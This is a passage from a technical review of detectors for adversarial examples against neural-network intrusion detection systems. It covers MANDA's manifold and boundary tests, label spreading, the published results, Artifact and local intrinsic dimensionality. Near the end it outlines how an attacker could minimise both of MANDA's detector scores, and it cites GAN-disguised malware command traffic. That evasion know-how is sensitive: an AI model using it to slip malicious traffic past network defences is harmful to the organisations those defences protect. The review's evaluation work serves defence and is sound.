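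Command-and-control traffic, through which malware receives its instructions, is a much less favourable case. Its function depends on the content of the messages, so the operator can choose the timing and sizes of the packets fairly freely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Rigaki and Garcia, who used a GAN to make such traffic imitate Facebook chat and so evaded detection. A flow like that may be close to benign traffic, far from known attacks and still fully functional. Wang and colleagues exclude this position by definition, but an attacker could still reach it. In *Detection of on-manifold adversarial attacks via latent space transformation*, Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues likewise start from the observation that current methods often fail against attacks that imitate a model's training data.

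Nearness therefore depends on whether the chosen features record something the attack needs. This matters when interpreting MANDA's results because the published NSL-KDD figures cover only denial-of-service attacks. Wang and colleagues state that results for the dataset's other three attack categories were similar but give no numbers. One of those categories is attempts to gain administrator rights from an ordinary account, which work mostly through the commands sent.

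### How label spreading assigns a flow to a class

MANDA needs a way to decide which manifold a flow is near. Wang and colleagues use an algorithm now usually called label spreading, which Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues designed in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003) for data where only some points have labels. It assumes that nearby points tend to share a label, and that points in the same cluster or on the same manifold tend to share one even if they are far apart. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the first assumption.

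For a collection of $n$ flows, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of flows, $W_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, and set $W_{ii}=0$ so that no flow reinforces its own label. The width $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
2. Rescale the similarities to $S = D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the sum of each row of $W$. The next step needs this rescaling in order to converge.
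3. Build a matrix $Y$ with one row per flow and one column per class. It contains a 1 where a flow's class is known and 0 everywhere else. Starting from $F(0)=Y$, repeat
$$F(t+1) = \alpha S F(t) + (1-\alpha) Y .$$
4. When $F$ stops changing, assign each flow to the class with the largest entry in its row.

In each round, every flow takes in class information from its neighbours and also keeps some of its original label. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 0.99 in their experiments. The process always settles, because the eigenvalues of $S$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and the repeated multiplication by $\alpha S$ makes the effect of earlier rounds shrink to nothing. The limit can also be computed directly:

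$$F^{*} = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha S)^{-1} Y .$$

Zhou and colleagues illustrated the method with two interlocking crescents of points, with only one labelled point in each. A nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels parts of the pattern because the tip of one crescent is closer to the other's labelled point than to its own. Label spreading passes the label from point to point along each crescent until the whole crescent shares it. Floods ranging from very fast to fairly slow might form a similar chain in feature space, in which case a slow flood would get its label from faster ones that it doesn't closely resemble.

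The algorithm labels a fixed set of points, but an intrusion detection system keeps receiving new flows. *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2006) shows how to extend such methods to new points without solving the whole problem again. Each new point receives an average of the values already computed for existing points, weighted by their similarity to it.

A small invented example shows what this gives. Let $\sigma = 0.1$, and suppose that a new flow has two malicious flows at distance 0.1 and one benign flow at distance 0.2, with everything else too far away to count. Each malicious neighbour has a similarity of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$, and the benign one has $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. If all three neighbours belong clearly to their own class, the malicious share is

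$$\frac{2 \times 0.607}{2 \times 0.607 + 0.135} \approx 0.90 .$$

With the benign class first, the result is the vector $p = (0.1, 0.9)$. Wang and colleagues' manifold model outputs a vector of this kind, with one probability per class.

In the example, doubling the distance cuts the similarity by more than three quarters. The method therefore needs known flows close to wherever a new one might appear. Bengio and colleagues showed that this becomes a serious limitation when the underlying manifold has many dimensions and is highly curved, because covering it then takes a very large number of examples.

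A flow far from all the known data may also receive a confident $p$, because a confident $p$ shows only which class is closer. If the nearest malicious flow is at distance 1.0 and the nearest benign flow at 1.1, both similarities are practically zero, but the malicious one is about 36,000 times larger. The weighted average then puts the flow firmly in the malicious class.

Neither version of the MANDA paper gives $\sigma$, $\alpha$ or the number of flows in the graph. A full similarity matrix for NSL-KDD's 125,973 training records would have almost 16 billion entries, so Wang and colleagues probably used a sample or kept only the strongest similarities. These choices affect how the test behaves in regions with few flows, and anyone reproducing it would have to guess them.

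### From two sets of probabilities to one score

The intrusion model produces its own vector of class probabilities, $q$. MANDA compares the two vectors with the score

$$\text{score}_1 = \lVert p \rVert + \lVert q \rVert - \lVert p + q \rVert ,$$

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. Two arrows that point the same way have a combined length equal to the sum of their lengths, so the score is zero when $p = q$. The more the arrows diverge, the shorter their sum and the higher the score. (The sum of absolute values would not work as a measure of length here, because it would make the score zero for every pair of probability vectors.)

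The flow from the example has $p=(0.1,0.9)$. If the intrusion model gives it $q=(0.9,0.1)$, each vector has length $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2} \approx 0.906$. Their sum is $(1,1)$, with length 1.414, so the score is $0.906 + 0.906 - 1.414 \approx 0.40$. The highest possible score with two classes is about 0.59.

| Where the altered attack lies | $p$ (benign, malicious) | $q$ (benign, malicious) | $\text{score}_1$ |
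|---|---|---|---|
| Near malicious flows only (Case A) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.40 |
| Near both kinds (Case B) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.09 |
| Near benign flows only (excluded by assumption) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 |

The test loses most of its power in case B. When the neighbours are evenly split, the score is 0.09 whether the intrusion model leans towards benign or malicious, so a clean flow in the overlap gets the same score as an adversarial example there. Wang and colleagues added the boundary test to deal with this case.

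The score is high when $p$ and $q$ disagree confidently; a difference in labels alone is not enough. With $p=(0.4,0.6)$ and $q=(0.6,0.4)$, the labels differ, but the score is only 0.03. With $p=(0.6,0.4)$ and $q=(1,0)$, the labels agree, and the score is 0.07. Making the intrusion model more certain of the benign label doesn't help the attacker either. If $p$ stays at $(0.1,0.9)$, raising the model's benign probability from 0.6 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.15 to 0.48. To lower the score, the attacker has to change $p$ by moving the flow towards known benign traffic.

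MANDA flags a flow if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores of clean flows. Overlap between the classes makes adversarial examples harder to detect because it lowers their scores and also raises the threshold by raising the scores of clean flows.

A mismatch can also occur because the intrusion model has misclassified a clean flow, as it did for 9.36% of clean flows on NSL-KDD. If label spreading classifies such a flow correctly, the two vectors disagree just as they would for an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their argument by assuming that the intrusion model is accurate. In practice, the manifold model is a second classifier, and the test detects any disagreement between the two. A defender might want to know about an ordinary missed attack, but flagging it would count as a false positive for the detector.

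### The attack used to test it

Wang and colleagues generated their adversarial examples with modified versions of FGSM, BIM and CW. The journal version states the restrictions as

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le L && \text{for the flow as a whole,}\\
&|x'_i - x_i| \le \rho R_i && \text{for each feature the attack may change,}\\
&x'_i = x_i && \text{for categorical and functional features,}\\
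&x'_i = f_{ji}(x'_j) && \text{for each feature } i \text{ correlated with a feature } j .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $L$ is the largest total change, $R_i$ is the range of feature $i$, and $\rho$ is the fraction of that range by which the attack may change the feature. Categorical features, such as the protocol, count as functional by default. Wang and colleagues note that choosing the full set of functional features takes expert knowledge. The function $f_{ji}$ computes one feature from another.

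The target on NSL-KDD was a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, trained to separate denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic. Its accuracy without adversarial examples was 90.64%.

| Largest change per feature | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM | Accuracy under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its range | 84.48% | 83.84% | 77.02% |
| 5% of its range | 64.27% | 59.48% | 42.68% |
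| 10% of its range | 56.63% | 52.79% | 34.51% |
| No restrictions | 2.42% | 0.08% | 0.00% |

The detection experiments on traffic use the 5% limit.

It is unclear how much the rule about correlated features contributed. The conference version doesn't list this rule, yet both versions report identical NSL-KDD accuracies. Either Wang and colleagues applied the rule from the start without stating it, or the NSL-KDD results don't reflect it.

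The resulting adversarial examples are still feature vectors, although Wang and colleagues call them "problem-space" examples. They write in the conference paper that the examples "are not directly the sequences of attacking packets yet" and leave generating packets to other research. They did not replay any altered traffic, so they did not test whether a packet sequence exists for each vector or whether the altered floods would still disrupt a server.

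### What the manifold test detected

For each experiment, Wang and colleagues altered only test flows that the intrusion model had classified correctly. They kept the altered flows that fooled the model and added an equal number of randomly chosen clean flows. The clean flows included unaltered attacks, as a fair test requires. They don't mention whether the clean flows also included some the model had misclassified. Including those would make the test harder.

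The CICIDS2017 experiments used a model that also classifies the type of attack, with an accuracy of 98.2% on clean data. Wang and colleagues considered only attacks altered to look benign in these experiments. This model was easier to fool, and CW succeeded every time even when it could change each feature by only 1% of its range. The table gives the results for the manifold test alone.

| Attack | NSL-KDD: AUC | NSL-KDD: true-positive rate at 5% false positives | CICIDS2017: AUC | CICIDS2017: false-positive rate at 95% true positives |
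|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9792 | 94.04% | 0.9793 | 9.1% |
| BIM | 0.9714 | 98.41% | 0.9803 | 9.4% |
| CW | 0.9805 | 98.38% | 0.9642 | 3.8% |

In the detailed results, the highest detection rate in the NSL-KDD column is 98.41%, which the manifold test alone achieved against BIM. The paper's abstract gives this as the headline figure for the whole of MANDA, and the introduction ties it to CW, but the combined detector's rate against CW was 95.93%.

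These results are strong, and the AUC hardly changes between two datasets with different features. The test did about as well on MNIST, with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.976 across four attacks. For MNIST, Wang and colleagues first used part of an autoencoder to compress each image to 64 numbers, so the known examples had fewer dimensions to cover. They describe no such compression for traffic.

The test catches fewer adversarial examples at low false-positive rates. On NSL-KDD, it caught nearly every BIM example once the false-positive rate reached 5%, so the part of the ROC curve above 5% contributes almost its maximum to the AUC. Since the overall AUC is 0.9714, the curve must be much lower before that point. The published figures imply an average true-positive rate of 43% to 46% for BIM across false-positive rates from 0 to 5%, compared with 61% to 64% for CW and 58% to 70% for FGSM. A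 defender who can tolerate only 1% false alarms should therefore not expect to catch 98% of adversarial examples.

MANDA's experiments cannot confirm the assumption that an adversarial example keeps the essential property of its class, although Wang and colleagues state that they do. No feature could move by more than 5% of its range, so the altered flows had to stay fairly close to where they started, whether or not they still worked as attacks. The results show that the test recognises flows that have moved a short way across the boundary, but not that an attack's function would keep it near other attacks if the attacker could make larger changes. On a real network, only the protocol and the needs of the attack limit those changes.

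One of the paper's results fits poorly even with the claim about nearness under small changes. Wang and colleagues also tried their examples on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flow by a vote among the closest training flows. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 33% under FGSM, 38% under BIM and 51% under CW. For many of the altered flows, then, the closest known flows belonged mostly to the wrong class. Label spreading can still get such flows right because it follows whole clusters instead of counting a few neighbours, a difference the two crescents illustrate. But in that case the manifold test works more because of the shape of the clusters in these datasets than because of closeness, and it might not work as well on a network where benign and malicious clusters run into each other.

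The attacks in these experiments were also designed only to fool the intrusion model, not to move a flow towards known benign traffic. In 2026, *NetDiffuser* re-examined MANDA using its own diffusion-generated flows.

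## MANDA's boundary test and the combined detector

MANDA's manifold test provides little information where benign and malicious flows overlap, because a flow's neighbours there belong to both classes. The second test instead adds small random changes to the flow and measures how much the intrusion model's output varies. A large variation suggests that the flow lies near the decision boundary, where many attacks place their adversarial examples.

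### Why adversarial examples end up near the boundary

An attacker who wants the smallest change has no reason to continue once the label has flipped. With $\kappa = 0$, the CW attack ends just across the decision boundary, because the penalty in its objective is zero there and moving further only makes the change larger.

FGSM and BIM examples stay near the decision boundary only if the perturbation limit is tight. FGSM takes one step of fixed size, which can carry a flow well past the boundary if it started nearby. BIM keeps increasing the model's loss within the limit, so it tends to move the flow further past the boundary unless the attacker stops it early.

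Wang and colleagues argue from the position of the manifolds instead of the attacker's wish for a small change. Their Proposition 1 has four conditions:

1. The benign and malicious manifolds are not fully separable, but most flows are still distinguishable.
2. The intrusion model has optimised accuracy.
3. A clean flow $x$ has an adversarial counterpart $x' = x + \eta$ that receives the opposite label.
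4. $x'$ keeps the essential property of the malicious class.

Under these conditions, they claim, $x'$ lies very close to the decision boundary with high probability.

They give no proof and don't define "very close". Presumably, they reason that the fourth condition keeps $x'$ among malicious flows, while the second puts nearly all malicious flows on the malicious side of the boundary. Only a thin strip of the malicious region would then lie on the benign side, and $x'$ would have to be in it. However, high accuracy limits only the number of misclassified attacks, which could still lie far from the boundary. If some of them are of one kind and sit well inside the benign side, an altered flow could join them there and still be malicious.

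The third condition also sets no limit on the size of $\eta$. In the journal version, this condition also covers benign flows altered to look malicious, but the fourth condition still refers only to the malicious class.

*Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022), a study of image classifiers, is more cautious. It describes closeness to the boundary as a good indicator of adversarial examples as attackers currently make them, but adds that adversarial examples far from the boundary may be possible.

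### What random noise measures

The test also needs most clean flows to have stable outputs, or it will flag them too. Wang and colleagues write that very few correctly classified clean inputs are close to the boundary, and attribute this to the "curse of dimensionality". They cite *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* by Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), which argues nearly the opposite, that natural images in a high-dimensional space usually lie close to a decision boundary but very few directions lead to it. An attack that follows the gradient finds such a direction easily, whereas random noise almost never does.

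A straight boundary shows why. Suppose a flow lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, and the noise on each feature has standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points directly at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many features there are. The noise therefore flips the label with probability

$$\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. With NSL-KDD's 121 features and $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noise vector has length $0.1 \times \sqrt{121} = 1.1$. A clean flow at distance 0.5 nevertheless changes label only about three times in ten million. An adversarial example that stopped 0.02 past the boundary changes label 42% of the time.

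The test can therefore work even if clean flows are fairly close to the boundary, as long as their distance is several times $\sigma$.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over from images to traffic. Yu and colleagues found that their two assumptions about natural images held on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise, which they attributed to its training. They also expected clean CIFAR-10 images to lie comparatively farther from the boundary because they have fewer dimensions. Flow vectors have even fewer, so by this reasoning clean flows may well lie far from the boundary, as Wang and colleagues assume, but because of their low dimensionality rather than a high one.

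### How the test scores a flow

The boundary test works in three steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the flow and add fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each one.
2. Run the intrusion model on every copy, which gives the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_N$.
3. Compute
$$\text{score}_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i\rVert - \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \right\rVert .$$

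The first term is the average length of the output vectors, and the second is the length of their average. If all the outputs agree, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If half the outputs are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and half are $(0.1, 0.9)$, each has length 0.906, but their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with length 0.707, so the score is about 0.20. For two copies, $\text{score}_2$ is exactly half the value that the manifold test's formula would give for the same pair of vectors.

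| Outputs for the noisy copies | Average length | Length of average | $\text{score}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0 |
| 90% (0.9, 0.1), 10% (0.1, 0.9) | 0.906 | 0.840 | 0.07 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.906 | 0.707 | 0.20 |
| Half (0.55, 0.45), half (0.45, 0.55) | 0.711 | 0.707 | 0.004 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0.6, 0.4) | 0.861 | 0.825 | 0.04 |

A flow on the boundary gets a high score only if the model's output changes steeply there; the score does not simply count flipped labels. In the fourth row, the copies split evenly between two labels, but the score is almost zero because the model is never confident. In the last row, every copy has the same label, and the score is ten times higher.

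Wang and colleagues don't report the values of $N$ and $\sigma$ in their experiments. $\sigma$ matters most because it determines how far from the boundary a flow can be and still look unstable. As written, their algorithm also adds noise to every feature, including those that encode the protocol. The model can process copies that aren't possible flows, but the score then depends partly on how it treats vectors unlike anything in its training data.

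### The boundary test on its own

The table gives the results for the boundary test alone, on the same constrained attacks as in the manifold experiments.

| Attack | NSL-KDD: AUC | NSL-KDD: true-positive rate at 5% false positives | CICIDS2017: AUC | CICIDS2017: false-positive rate at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.8471 | 17.27% | 0.6554 | 82.8% |
| BIM | 0.9340 | 27.91% | 0.6549 | 82.7% |
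| CW | 0.9439 | 71.00% | 0.8486 | 18.6% |

On both datasets the test did best against CW, as expected if CW's examples stop closest to the boundary. Those examples had not necessarily moved less than the others, since Wang and colleagues report the same $L_2$ change of 1.58 for all three attacks on NSL-KDD with the 5% limit on each feature. CW fooled the model more often, so its examples may include flows that started farther from the boundary and needed most of that change to reach it.

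Even on NSL-KDD, the boundary test caught only about one in six FGSM examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. On CICIDS2017, it had to flag 82.8% of clean flows to catch 95% of the FGSM examples. Flagging flows at random would catch the same share by flagging 95% of clean flows, so the test was only slightly better than guessing.

### One noise level for many boundaries

The CICIDS2017 model distinguishes several kinds of attack, so it has a boundary between each pair of classes. Wang and colleagues blame the poor results on using the same noise for all of them. They measure the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ as the average distance between their members,

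$$l_{ij} = \frac{1}{|c_i||c_j|}\sum_{x_a\in c_i}\sum_{x_b\in c_j}\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert_2 ,$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are sets of flows from the two classes.

The example has two points, each 0.8 from its nearest boundary. The point $x_a$ lies between two classes that are 1 apart, so 0.8 is a long way relative to that gap, while $x_b$ lies between two classes that are 100 apart, so 0.8 is very close. Noise with $\sigma = 2$ often carries both points across the boundary, so the test wrongly flags $x_a$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise rarely moves either point far enough to cross, and the test misses $x_b$.

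The formula for a straight boundary makes the difficulty clearer. It gives the following chances that noise will flip the label:

| Noise level | $x_a$ | $x_b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 2$ for both | 34% | 34% |
| $\sigma = 0.2$ for both | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| $\sigma = 0.2 \times l_{ij}$ | 0.003% | 48% |

No single value of $\sigma$ can separate the points, because they are equally far from their boundaries. Scaling the noise to the distance between the classes does separate them. Wang and colleagues list this adjustment among the paper's contributions in their introduction, but later call it potential future work and say that the version they tested uses constant noise.

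They checked the explanation indirectly by training three models on CICIDS2017, each of which separated benign traffic from one type of attack. Against FGSM, the boundary test's AUC rose from 0.6554 to between 0.8924 and 0.9498. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught between 59% and 95% of the adversarial examples. These results support the explanation but don't show that the noise was the cause, because each new model also had different boundaries and faced different adversarial examples.

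The MNIST classifier has ten classes, yet the boundary test reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97 across four attacks, so having many boundaries is evidently not a problem in itself. Handwritten digits may be more evenly spaced than types of network traffic, although Wang and colleagues don't report the distances.

Scaled noise might not solve the problem completely. The average distance $l_{ij}$ is large whenever the classes are spread out, even if they overlap, so noise scaled to it could be far too strong. Noise that suits a typical flow in a class may also be wrong for many others in that class, because individual inputs lie at different distances from the boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the nearest boundary varied widely among the images in a single dataset.

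### Combining the two scores

MANDA combines its tests by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the scores into a probability that the flow is adversarial:

$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1\,\text{score}_1 + w_2\,\text{score}_2)}} .$$

To find $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$, Wang and colleagues generate adversarial examples from the training data and mix them with clean inputs. They compute both scores for each input, label it adversarial or clean, and fit the regression to these scores and labels.

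An example with invented weights, $w_1 = w_2 = 15$ and $b = -2.5$, shows what the second score adds. An adversarial example near both kinds of traffic might have a manifold score of only 0.09 but a boundary score of 0.20, which gives a probability of 0.86. A clean flow in the same region with the same manifold score and a perfectly stable output gets 0.24 and passes. But if the clean flow is near the boundary, its boundary score may also be 0.20, and the regression then gives both the same probability. This is likely to happen often where the classes overlap, because the boundary has to run through clean traffic there, so the boundary test is least reliable in the region for which Wang and colleagues introduced it.

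The regression also needs adversarial examples for training, a requirement Wang and colleagues criticise in two earlier statistical detectors. MANDA depends on such examples less than a detector built entirely from them, because each of its tests can run alone with a threshold set on clean data, and the regression has only three numbers to learn. But the best weights depend on the attack, and the paper doesn't name the attack used for training or explain whether each experiment had its own regression. If the training and test examples came from the same attack, the results assume that the defender knows which attack to expect.

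### Does the combination help?

The comparison with the manifold test is closer than MANDA's design would suggest.

| Attack | NSL-KDD, true-positive rate at 5% false positives: manifold test | Same: combined | CICIDS2017, false-positive rate at 95% true positives: manifold test | Same: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 92.88% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| BIM | 98.41% | 98.04% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
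| CW | 98.38% | 95.93% | 3.8% | 2.5% |

At this threshold on NSL-KDD, adding the boundary test made detection slightly worse against every attack. The regression could have given the boundary score no weight, so the weights it learned in training were probably not the best ones for this threshold.

The combined detector missed 4.07% of CW examples. This is about two and a half times the 1.59% miss rate implied by the paper's headline detection rate of 98.41%, which comes from the manifold test under BIM.

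The combined detector looks better under stricter limits on false alarms. Against CW on NSL-KDD, it had a higher AUC than the manifold test (0.9851 versus 0.9805), even though it caught fewer examples at a 5% false-positive rate. Both detectors caught every CW example at 15%, so most of the advantage must come from false-positive rates below 5%. The published figures imply that the combined detector caught 70% to 78% of CW examples on average over that range, and the manifold test 61% to 64%. The gain against BIM was much smaller, and for FGSM the figures don't show which detector was ahead.

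On CICIDS2017, the combination reduced the false-positive rate by about a quarter for FGSM and BIM and by a third for CW, even though the boundary test alone was close to guessing against FGSM and BIM. A weak score can still help if its errors fall on different flows from the other score's. The combination did not help at every threshold, since the AUC fell from 0.9793 to 0.9643 for FGSM and from 0.9803 to 0.9687 for BIM.

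Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the boundary test finding adversarial examples that are close to neither manifold. This conflicts with their own theory, which rules out such examples and in which they introduce the boundary test for flows close to both manifolds. The results have also proved hard to reproduce exactly. *NetDiffuser* reports an AUC of only 0.8898 for the combined detector against ordinary FGSM on CICIDS2017, even with a two-class model that should have suited the boundary test better.

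### An attack that aims for confidence

In the 2021 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The journal version adds an experiment with an attacker who knows about it and tries to avoid the decision boundary. The attack is a form of CW that aims for a chosen gap between the model's confidence in the wrong class and in the true one. With two classes, a gap of 10% means probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and a gap of 80% means 0.9 and 0.1.

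| Confidence gap | AUC of boundary test | AUC of manifold test | AUC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9320 | 0.9649 | 0.9521 |
| 20% | 0.9303 | 0.9653 | 0.9571 |
| 40% | 0.9026 | 0.9654 | 0.9705 |
| 80% | 0.8950 | 0.9686 | 0.9800 |

As Wang and colleagues expected, the boundary test became weaker and the manifold test remained effective. A more confident wrong label makes the mismatch between the model's label and those of the flow's neighbours more obvious.

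The boundary test lost less than one might expect, probably because a model can be highly confident about an input close to the boundary. Suppose the log-odds of the benign label, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by 20 for each unit of distance past the boundary. The benign probability is then 0.55 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.9 at a distance of 0.11, where noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would still flip the label 14% of the time. At a distance of 0.23, the benign probability would be 0.99 and the same noise would flip the label only about 1% of the time. An attacker who went beyond a gap of 80% might therefore weaken the test considerably more.

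The combined detector's results are harder to explain. Its AUC was below the manifold test's at a gap of 10%, where the boundary test was strongest, and above it at 80%, where the boundary test was weakest. The weights may have suited confident examples better, but the paper doesn't state whether the regression changed between gaps. It also doesn't report how many flows reached each gap, so the four rows may describe quite different sets of flows.

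Wang and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but it adapts to only one of the two tests. Nothing in it tries to lower the manifold score, and its pursuit of confidence raises that score. The manifold test's success was therefore predictable, and it reveals little about an attacker who targets both tests. Such an attacker could minimise

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert + c\,L(x') + \lambda_1\,\text{score}_1(x') + \lambda_2\,\text{score}_2(x'),$$

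where $L$ is the penalty for missing the target label and $c$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance. Random noise is not much of an obstacle to this. As Yu and colleagues point out, an informed attacker can average over many noise samples while searching for the change. The manifold score could enter the calculation too if the detector classifies new flows by a smooth weighted average of their neighbours, as in the extension of label spreading by Bengio and colleagues. An attacker without the detector's reference flows would have to approximate them with other traffic.

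Moving the flow towards known benign traffic lowers its manifold score and often takes it farther from the boundary, which lowers its boundary score too. A flow that moves far enough into the benign region can therefore pass both tests. Yu and colleagues anticipated a similar move against their image detector and added a check that MANDA lacks. It flags inputs from which a gradient attack needs unusually many steps to change the label, so an image that escapes the noise test by moving deeper into the wrong class may fail this check.

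## Density, local dimension and entropy: Artifact, DLL-IDS and a latent-space detector

MANDA uses a flow's features and the intrusion model's final probabilities. A neural-network intrusion model also computes intermediate values in its hidden layers, and each layer changes the flow's position relative to other flows. Training tends to separate the classes in the later layers, so an altered flow may stand out there even if its original features look ordinary. Artifact and DLL-IDS both use hidden-layer values to look for such flows, while a more recent detector measures entropy in a learned representation of the traffic.

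### Density and dropout in Artifact

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, designed a detector for image classifiers that later papers call Artifact. They assume that an adversarial example lies off the manifold of real data. If it is far from the class that the classifier assigns it, few known members of that class will surround it. To measure this, Artifact adds up the similarities between the input and the training examples of the predicted class $t$:

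$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of values in the last hidden layer. A low density is suspicious. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how close an example must be to count. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between the training examples, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs the edges of the class.

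Unlike MANDA's manifold test, Artifact can recognise a flow that is far from every class, because such a flow has low density. However, clean traffic from an application that wasn't in the training data also has low density.

Artifact's other measure is for adversarial examples close to both the wrong class and the decision boundary. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. Feinman and colleagues leave dropout on after training and run each input through the network $T = 50$ times, which gives the outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$. The uncertainty is

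$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i^\top \hat y_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\Big).$$

The variance of the outputs is zero when they all agree. If half are (0.9, 0.1) and half are (0.1, 0.9), it is $0.82 - 0.50 = 0.32$. MANDA's boundary test uses the same idea but adds noise to the flow instead of the neural network.

Uncertainty and density often catch different examples. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, one that stopped when the label changed and one that continued well past the boundary. Uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of examples from the first version, but in only 4.0% from the second. Density was lower than for the original in 76.4% of examples from the first version and 98.8% from the second. Neither measure works well on an example that is close to the wrong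 class and far from the boundary, a case that Feinman and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. An attack that imitates benign traffic is meant to produce such examples.

A logistic regression combines the two measures. Its AUC over all the attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The inputs the detector had to pass included randomly disturbed images, so it could not do well by flagging every disturbance. But Feinman and colleagues trained the regression on adversarial examples made with the same attacks they used for testing, yet they describe the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm" and criticise an earlier detector for needing such examples.

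### Artifact as a baseline on traffic

Wang and colleagues used Artifact as the main competitor to MANDA, with these results:

| Attack | NSL-KDD: AUC | NSL-KDD: true-positive rate at 5% false positives | NSL-KDD: same at 15% | CICIDS2017: AUC | CICIDS2017: false-positive rate at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.8984 | 12.60% | 96.63% | 0.9219 | 41.9% |
| BIM | 0.9023 | 14.78% | 96.31% | 0.9119 | 43.9% |
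| CW | 0.9123 | 28.07% | 97.66% | 0.8271 | 65.3% |

On NSL-KDD, Artifact missed over 70% of the adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate, even though its AUC was about 0.9. One possible reason is that the test set contains 14 kinds of attack that are absent from the training set. Unaltered flows of these kinds would have a low density, so they could score as more suspicious than most of the adversarial examples.

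Part of the gap between Artifact and MANDA may come from how Wang and colleagues set up the comparison. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) criticises Artifact for working only with networks that use dropout. Wang and colleagues don't mention dropout when they describe their NSL-KDD intrusion model, so it is unclear how they calculated the uncertainty. They also don't report the bandwidth, and the best value can vary widely between datasets. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) found a best bandwidth of 3.79 for MNIST but 0.26 for CIFAR-10. *NetDiffuser* tested Artifact on traffic again in 2026.

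### Counting dimensions instead of neighbours

Ma and colleagues argued that density can miss an adversarial example even with a good bandwidth. They drew a normal point and an adversarial point that had the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours (50) within the same distance, and the same average distance to those neighbours. The points differed only in how their neighbours were arranged.

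Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures this arrangement by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data lie evenly along a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet the number rises fourfold, and in a solid block eightfold. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The LID at $x$ is

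$$\text{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

For data spread evenly over an $m$-dimensional surface, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the formula gives exactly $m$. Real data are less regular, so the result is usually not a whole number.

A detector has only a finite sample, so it estimates LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean examples:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

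Take $k=4$ and three invented flows:

| Flow | Distances to the four nearest clean flows | Average of $\ln(r_i/r_k)$ | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.171 | 5.8 |
| C | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 | −0.015 | 68 |

Flows A and B both have four neighbours within a distance of 1, so counting neighbours does not distinguish them. B's neighbours are all close to a distance of 1, which is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most of the volume is far from the centre.

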